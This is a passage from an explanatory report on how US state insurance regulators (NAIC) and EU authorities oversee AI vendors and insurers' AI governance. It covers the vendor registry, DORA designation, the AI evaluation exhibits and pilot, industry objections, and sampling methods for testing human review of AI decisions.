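Panesso said a model can take months or years to develop and that disclosing it in a public filing could harm the vendor's business. APCIA added that lawyers might obtain the documents by subpoena and competitors might use them to copy the model. AHIP, which represents health insurers, pointed out in the same set of letters that filings are public records in most states.

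Under the July draft, the NAIC would treat everything in the registry as confidential. The NAIC is not subject to any state's open records law. It would share information that a vendor marks as confidential only with states that have the legal power to keep it secret. Some states may need new statutes first, so regulators in different states could see different amounts of information about the same vendor.

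Hackers can steal information even when it is legally confidential. In June 2026 they breached the NAIC system that assigns investment designations for insurers, and some systems were still offline in late August, as Recamara (2026) reported in *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach*. The NAIC would also host the vendor registry, which did not exist at the time of the breach. The breach has already raised questions about another NAIC project, a portal where insurers would report cyberattacks. According to Carlton Fields, the head of the portal's working group asked for a clear explanation of the portal's security before the project goes further.

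Secrecy is therefore a good reason to limit what the registry stores, but a much weaker reason to keep regulators or consumers uninformed. The registry could hold governance documents, version numbers and customer lists, while regulators read the sensitive model files on the vendor's own systems. In August, Nevada's regulators sensibly proposed keeping a model's mathematics, weights and methods confidential while letting consumers learn that an insurer had used a vendor's model and what data about them went into it. A homeowner could then point out that the photograph was older than her new roof, and a competitor would learn almost nothing about the model.

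### Repeated work and the cost to small vendors

Insurers already have to investigate their vendors, and several trade bodies argued that registration would duplicate that work. They are partly right. If the roof-score vendor had 40 insurers as customers in 20 states, a registry could replace 20 sets of questions from regulators with one. The 40 insurers would still send their own questionnaires, because the draft does not give them access to the vendor's answers. Letting vendors give insurers the same documents they give regulators would remove much of that repetition, though each insurer would still need to run its own tests.

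The American InsurTech Council (AITC), which represents insurance technology companies, argued that fixed compliance costs would push small vendors out and leave the market to large ones. A registration cost of $50,000 a year would be 5% of revenue for a vendor that earns $1 million but trivial for one that earns $1 billion. Eric Ellsworth of the consumer group Consumers' Checkbook replied that a light compulsory registration would resemble the forms vendors already fill in for new clients. Nobody estimated the cost in the February discussion, so it is hard to say who is right.

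AITC's proposed exemptions do not fit its argument very well. It wanted to exempt vendors that earn less than a quarter of their revenue from insurance, which would include the world's largest technology companies. It also suggested exempting vendors that serve perhaps five to ten insurers, but five large insurers can have tens of millions of customers. An exemption based on the number of people a model affects would protect small vendors without also exempting the most influential ones.

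Voluntary registration answers most of the cost objection, but the vendors most likely to register are those with good documentation and many insurance clients. A company with poor records, or one for which insurance is a sideline, has little reason to join. The registry would then mainly cover the vendors regulators are least worried about, unless insurers started to insist on registration. The ACLI noted that small insurers have less power to make vendors register.

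### When insurers treat registration as approval

Insurers might also use registration as a reason to check less. AHIP proposed letting insurers use vendors on an approved list "without further review". The ACLI more cautiously described registration as recognition of a vendor's policies and management, after which insurers could adjust their checks on new vendors but would still examine the models.

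AHIP's proposal would weaken oversight because a vendor's documents do not show how well its model works on a particular insurer's claims. A vendor with excellent version control, qualified staff and complete documentation could still have supplied the motor fraud tool that found fewer frauds than promised.

The December draft made the confusion more likely because one of its stages was called "Applied with governance approval". The July draft dropped the stages and describes no assessment of the documents before a vendor joins, so a vendor would register by submitting its documents and making certain promises. The draft repeats that insurers must validate and monitor models themselves, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes that the registry is not designed as a licensing regime. But a vendor's sales staff will probably mention its registration to insurers, and a purchasing manager may take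 it as a good sign about the model. The NAIC could help by giving registered vendors a standard statement to use that says no regulator has tested their products.

### How the EU oversees critical providers

Under Article 31 of DORA, EIOPA and its counterparts for banking and securities, the EBA and ESMA, jointly designate critical technology providers. They consider how badly a provider's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its financial clients are, how much those clients rely on it for critical functions, whether directly or through subcontractors, and how easily the provider could be replaced. Providers can ask for designation, but the authorities can also designate those that have not asked or registered.

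In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, which named 19 providers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, software companies such as SAP and Oracle, consultancies such as Accenture, and the data company Bloomberg. Each provider has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer.

The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for instance to security or subcontracting. If a provider obstructs a request or an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily payment of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €73 billion, that is up to €2 million a day, or about €365 million in total. The NAIC draft would not give any state regulator comparable powers.

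However, the payments do not enforce the recommendations. A provider has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't. If it leaves a serious risk unresolved, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend their use of the service. The final sanction therefore applies to the provider's customers, as in the NAIC draft, and is just as hard to use against a provider that everyone needs.

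The two schemes reach quite different AI suppliers.

| Supplier | NAIC's July draft | DORA designation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that hosts insurers' models | No, if it only hosts them | Yes for the largest |
| Developer that sells a general language model directly to insurers | Probably not, because it did not design the model for insurance | Possible, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the first list |
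| Vendor of a motor pricing model | Yes, if it registers | Unlikely, because few financial firms depend on it |
| Vendor of a motor fraud tool | No | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Vendor of a life underwriting score | No | Unlikely, for the same reason |

An insurer can also buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The overseer can then examine how Microsoft runs and secures the service, but it cannot inspect OpenAI as a designated provider. Some suppliers are exempt from designation even if they are important. Providers that serve only domestic financial firms in a single member state are exempt. This might include the only company with a claims model in a small country's language. Financial firms that sell technology to other financial firms are also exempt, so a reinsurer that supplies its own underwriting software to dozens of life insurers could not be designated.

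Even for a designated provider, oversight mainly covers whether its services are secure, available and well managed. DORA also mentions service quality, which might cover a badly degraded model. But it does not require the overseer to test whether a model treats customers fairly, so a cloud service that ran reliably but produced wrong denials could pass an inspection.

The AI Act's duties for providers will cover part of what DORA misses. They will apply to the vendor of a new life underwriting score, whatever its size, but not to the vendor of a tool that detects motor insurance fraud. A fraud tool that wrongly flags one honest customer in 12 could therefore be in use on both sides of the Atlantic without any insurance supervisor directly overseeing its vendor.

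## How supervisors examine an insurer's AI controls

US state regulators can question an insurer about a fraud tool it uses, even if they cannot question the tool's vendor. The model bulletin lists documents that examiners may request, as the Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) noted when it issued its own version. From March 2026, regulators in 12 states tried out a more detailed set of questions. They first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement by August, according to NAIC.

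The new name is more accurate because the questions supplement the handbooks that examiners already use. Those handbooks cover financial examinations, which check whether an insurer can pay its claims, and market conduct examinations, which check how it treats customers. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* that regulators do not have to use the Supplement.

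### The four exhibits

The draft that NAIC (2026) released at the end of August has four questionnaires, called exhibits.

| Exhibit | What the insurer reports |
|---|---|
| A: extent of use | The number of AI systems and models in 12 named areas, from marketing to reinsurance, and in any others that matter |
| B: governance | How the board, managers and staff control AI, including vendors' systems, as a narrative or a checklist |
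| C: high-risk models | Fifteen items about each model, including its version, purpose, maker, limits and last test |
| D: data | Which of 25 types of data each model uses, how it uses them and which vendor supplied them |

An examiner can stop after Exhibit A if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only where the risk is low. The examiner makes that decision from the insurer's own counts, which can mislead. Exhibit A has a row for utilisation review, but the columns for direct consumer impact leave out models that only provide information. UnitedHealth says nH Predict helps staff plan discharges and set dates for checks, while doctors decide on coverage. An insurer with a similar tool could argue that it should report one AI system in that row and no models with a direct consumer impact. Examiners should ask about any row with systems in the first column and zeros in the impact columns.

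Exhibit A also counts generative and agentic models together, so the count does not separate a tool that summarises letters from an agent that pays claims. An examiner can tell them apart from the use-case column if the insurer describes them properly. The difference is becoming more important. In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators about a UK AI Security Institute review of more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for agents over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%. Servers that can make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures are not specific to insurance.

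### Questions about people and vendors

In the February draft, reproduced in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), regulators asked insurers to discuss AI systems with a material consumer impact but did not mention human review. In the August draft, they asked more specifically whether there is a "human in the loop", whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how staff find and resolve errors, and whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced the system.

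The questions about volume and staffing are probably more revealing than the question of whether a human is involved. Cigna could have answered that PxDx had a human in the loop, because a doctor signed each denial. But an examiner who learned that there were more than 300,000 denials in two months, as ProPublica reported, would have asked how many doctors signed them.

The draft does not specify what evidence should support each answer. The suggestions below apply the tests from earlier sections.

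| Subject of the question | Answer that shows only a policy | Evidence that the control worked |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | A procedure under which a handler reviews every denial | Randomly chosen denials with the reviewer's notes, review times and catch rates for planted errors |
| Staff reductions | A statement that enough reviewers remain | Reviewers and files per day, before and after the launch |
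| Testing of vendors' systems | The vendor's validation report | The insurer's own test on closed claims, with pass marks set beforehand |
| AI used by outside claims administrators | A contract clause on responsible AI | A sample of the administrator's denials that the insurer decided again |
| Whether the insurer can modify a purchased model | A promise of support from the vendor | A dated request for a change, the new version and the results of a retest |
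| Monitoring after launch | A screenshot of a dashboard | An alert, the action someone took and the effect on later decisions |

Regulators are also looking at change histories, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. An examiner could compare the vendor's list of versions with the dates of the insurer's tests. If the vendor released six versions in a year and the insurer tested two, the insurer used four untested versions, even if its policy required testing each one.

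Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland suggested a Colorado law, SB 26-189, to regulators in June as a possible model for human review, according to the minutes from NAIC (2026). She said the law requires companies to designate a trained person with authority to override consequential automated decisions. An examiner could ask who that person is, what training they had and when they last overrode a decision.

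### A policy and proof that it worked

A policy shows only what an insurer intended, so the insurer also needs records that staff made at the time to show that they followed it. Suppose the travel insurer whose model misread dates had a written rule to check denial rates every week. The rule would have looked good in Exhibit B, but an examiner who asked for the report of 9 March would have found that nobody had run the check.

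Imsirovic's presentation centred on this distinction. He said that insurers with identical policies may control their AI systems differently from day to day, and that a monitoring dashboard proves little if nobody acts on it. He would look at what a company did when monitoring found a problem, and for cases where a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. For a vendor's system, he would want to know whether the insurer can see a change, test its effect and return to a safe version. He was not announcing new criteria for AM Best's ratings. An insurer that can produce records of these actions and controls for a rating agency can also give them to an examiner.

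Many insurers may find that difficult. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, asked whether companies were starting to put their procedures in writing. Imsirovic replied that the most consistent answer he hears about governance is that a human is in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversation and has not seen much documentation. This is one analyst's impression, and AM Best has no official process for collecting this information. Still, hearing that answer so often is worrying because a human in the loop may do little.

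### Ten cases in which a person stepped in

Suppose an examiner asks a motor insurer for ten cases from the past year in which a person changed or stopped an AI output. For each, she wants the model's output and version, the evidence the reviewer saw, the change, the reason and the time of each step. The insurer sends these:

| Cases | What the records show | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A handler raised a repair estimate because the photographs showed damage that the image model had missed | Yes |
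| 2 | A handler corrected the spelling of a customer's name | No, because the decision stayed the same |
| 1 | A handler raised a payment after the driver complained | No, because the first review had missed the error |
| 1 | A handler wrote the reason for an override three days after the examiner's request arrived | Not without another record from the time |
| 1 | A manager switched off automatic payments for a day because estimates for a new type of car were too low | Yes, if the system's logs confirm it |

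At most six of the ten cases are good evidence. The examiner then asks what happened after the five corrected estimates. If all five involved the same type of headlamp and nobody told the vendor, the handlers were doing their job but the insurer was not learning from their corrections. Automatic payments for that headlamp were probably too low as well, so the examiner should ask whether the insurer looked for the customers who received them.

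Even ten excellent cases would prove only that people can step in, because the insurer chose them and a poor review team can find ten good examples. The two teams compared earlier each made 186 overrides in 5,000 reviews. Team A was right in 90 of its overrides and Team B in 170, but either team could provide ten perfect files.

The examiner would learn more by asking for a list of all overrides and picking ten from each team at random. She could expect about five of Team A's to be correct and nine of Team B's. Team A would have eight or more correct only about one time in 25, and Team B would have seven or fewer correct about one time in 20. With the same number of files, she can tell the teams apart fairly well, as long as the insurer does not choose the files.

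Overrides still don't show the errors that reviewers missed. Team A missed 110 errors in the 4,814 outputs it accepted, so a sample of ten of those files would contain no error about four times in five. If the examiner took 200 accepted files from each team, she would expect to find about five errors at Team A and one at Team B. At 40 minutes a file, checking each team's 200 files would take 133 hours. She would save time by first asking for the insurer's own planted-error tests and then checking a few of the files behind them.

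An insurer that cannot find ten cases is not necessarily failing, because its system may be new or very accurate. The examiner should ask the insurer for evidence of that accuracy. She should not treat ten as a quota, because a quota, like any minimum override rate, would encourage needless overrides.

### How the 12-state pilot worked

The February plan named ten states: Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana joined later. Regulators had planned to start using the tool in January, but the pilot began in March. It was due to run until the end of September, although some states could finish later.

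Each state chose from the insurers based there. According to the March minutes from NAIC (2026), most states selected between one and ten, and two sent questions to more than ten. They chose more property, casualty and life insurers than health insurers, although the most serious public disputes about human review concern health coverage. The pilot may have shown whether insurers understand the questions, but it was a weaker test of whether the questions would expose a problem like the one alleged at Cigna.

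Some states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent a separate questionnaire. By June, at least one state had reached Exhibit C and others had not yet sent anything. The regulators held nearly weekly calls and took training in data science, compliance and governance.

For an insurer, a trial may have differed little from an examination. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised companies to treat a request as a chance to shape the rules but also as a "de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could affect the scope of later examinations.

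The lessons regulators published by the summer were mostly about the form. Regulators found that AI use varied widely between companies and types of insurance, that some questions and definitions needed clarifying, and that coordination between states was invaluable. Nicole Crockett of Florida called the process effective. None of this shows how well insurers control their AI systems, and the public is unlikely to see results for individual companies because of the pilot's confidentiality rules.

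Regulators made several changes in the August draft based on the pilot. They replaced the February checklist's question about how an insurer handles "residual" risk, which remains after controls, with one about inherent risk, which exists before controls. Insurers can therefore no longer count their reviewers' work when they answer. Regulators also added questions about how the insurer explains its models' recommendations and decisions, and how it monitors and tests vendors' systems.

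Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported on 17 September that the NAIC was broadening the pilot. The change appears smaller than the headline suggests, because the February draft's definition of AI already included machine learning. The August version added guidance on it and separate columns for generalised linear models, generative or agentic models, and other machine learning models. This would affect insurers that had left their older pricing models out of their answers.

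Regulators planned to consider a seventh version for adoption at their autumn meeting. The working group's NAIC page lists public discussions on 8 October and 2 November and a one-hour session on 16 November, but no vote. The final questions may therefore differ from the August draft.

### Industry's objections

Before the pilot began, eight trade associations (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC and RAA) objected to the process. Their joint letter, *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group’s AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, asked regulators to publish a third version of the tool for comment first. Regulators did discuss a revised draft publicly in February. The more lasting objections are to the tool's questions.

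| Objection | Regulators' answer | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The forms are a burden, especially for low-risk systems | Examiners can shorten them or stop after Exhibit A, and insurers can offer an existing inventory instead | Each examiner decides how much to ask |
| Answers may not stay confidential | The law of the state that asks will protect them | Protection may differ between an examination and a separate survey |
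| Several states may ask for the same information | States coordinate, and may accept answers an insurer gave elsewhere | They do not have to accept them |
| Key terms are unclear | The August draft defines more terms, including AI model and direct consumer impact | The definition of materiality fits financial risk better than harm to customers |

The objection about burden is strongest for Exhibit D. One APCIA member said it might be unable to describe the data behind a system that it licenses or that an outside claims administrator uses. ACLI wanted to remove the exhibit. But if an insurer cannot say what data a vendor's underwriting score uses, the examiner needs to know that. A fair compromise would be to accept "unknown" for a low-risk tool and, for a high-risk one, to ask what the insurer did to make up for the missing information.

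Michael Humphreys of Pennsylvania said his department would use the tool in financial analysis, and Ommen said Iowa would use it in financial examinations. Both processes keep companies' answers confidential. States that sent a separate questionnaire needed to identify another legal protection. Under the August draft, regulators are to cite the relevant statutes when they request information, so an insurer can at least check the protection before it answers.

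The complaint about definitions was also fair, and regulators accepted much of it. Lindsey Stephani of NAMIC, which represents mutual insurers, asked for clearer terms and a narrower scope. Wilson-Bilik said companies doubted that one tool could serve both financial and market conduct examinations. ACLI had wanted financial questions removed because the model bulletin concerns consumers. Regulators kept both subjects but now ask insurers to count models that affect consumers separately from those that affect finances.

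The new definition of materiality shows why it is awkward to combine reviews of financial risk and consumer harm. Materiality is defined as the dollar amount above which an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position would change. The travel insurer's date error led to €121,800 in late payments to 290 customers, all of whom had been wrongly denied. A large insurer could lose that sum without changing an examiner's view of its finances. Examiners looking at consumer harm should therefore set a second threshold based on how many people were affected and how badly.

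### Supervision in the EU and elsewhere

From August 2027, EIOPA plans to review how national supervisors apply its opinion, whereas the American questions go to insurers. The review could show that one authority accepts a written oversight policy while another examines case files, but it would not by itself show whether a particular insurer's reviewers catch errors.

The EU approach gives national supervisors more freedom to fit their questions to the local market, but an insurer in five countries may have to answer five sets of questions. If the review finds large differences, EIOPA could usefully compare the evidence each authority requests for the same kind of system, such as a motor claims model. Checking only whether each authority has an AI policy would be a mistake, as it is when examiners review insurers.

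The IAIS suggests that supervisors use question banks and surveys. With a question bank, a supervisor can choose five questions for a small insurer and 50 for a large one, and the answers to shared questions remain comparable. A survey can show how many insurers use a vendor or let a system deny claims, but the supervisor has to take the answers on trust. New York's recent questions about AI agents have the same limitation. It makes sense to survey the whole market first, then request case files from insurers with unusual answers and from a few chosen at random, since insurers with weak controls may have given reassuring answers.

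### Penalties for poor oversight

Public penalties specifically for an insurer's poor human oversight of AI are hard to find. The Illinois examination of Lemonade found poor claims investigations but did not separate the work of software from that of staff. The Dutch fine against Uber concerned missing human review, but a data protection authority imposed it and Uber is not an insurer.

US insurance law helps explain this. The Supplement defines an adverse consumer outcome as one that violates standards the department enforces, such as the laws on unfair claims settlement. A regulator can therefore penalise an insurer for wrongly denying claims without deciding whether a reviewer should have caught the error. But if reviewers approve every denial without reading it and the examiner's sample contains no unlawful denials, the regulator may have little to penalise unless a specific law requires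 the review, as California's does for decisions about medical necessity.

In Exhibit C, supervisors ask insurers to disclose past action over a high-risk model, including informal agreements, repayments to customers and fines. These disclosures could alert one state to a problem another state has already found, but only if the insurer classified the model as high-risk and the law permits disclosure.

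Examiners also need the skill to judge the answers. Dorothy Andrews of the NAIC told regulators in March that effective oversight requires both insurers and state departments to have enough expertise to review reports, follow up on risks and enforce consequences. A department with one data scientist and 80 insurers to supervise could not retest many models, but it could ask each insurer for a full list of overrides, pick ten and have an experienced claims examiner read the files.
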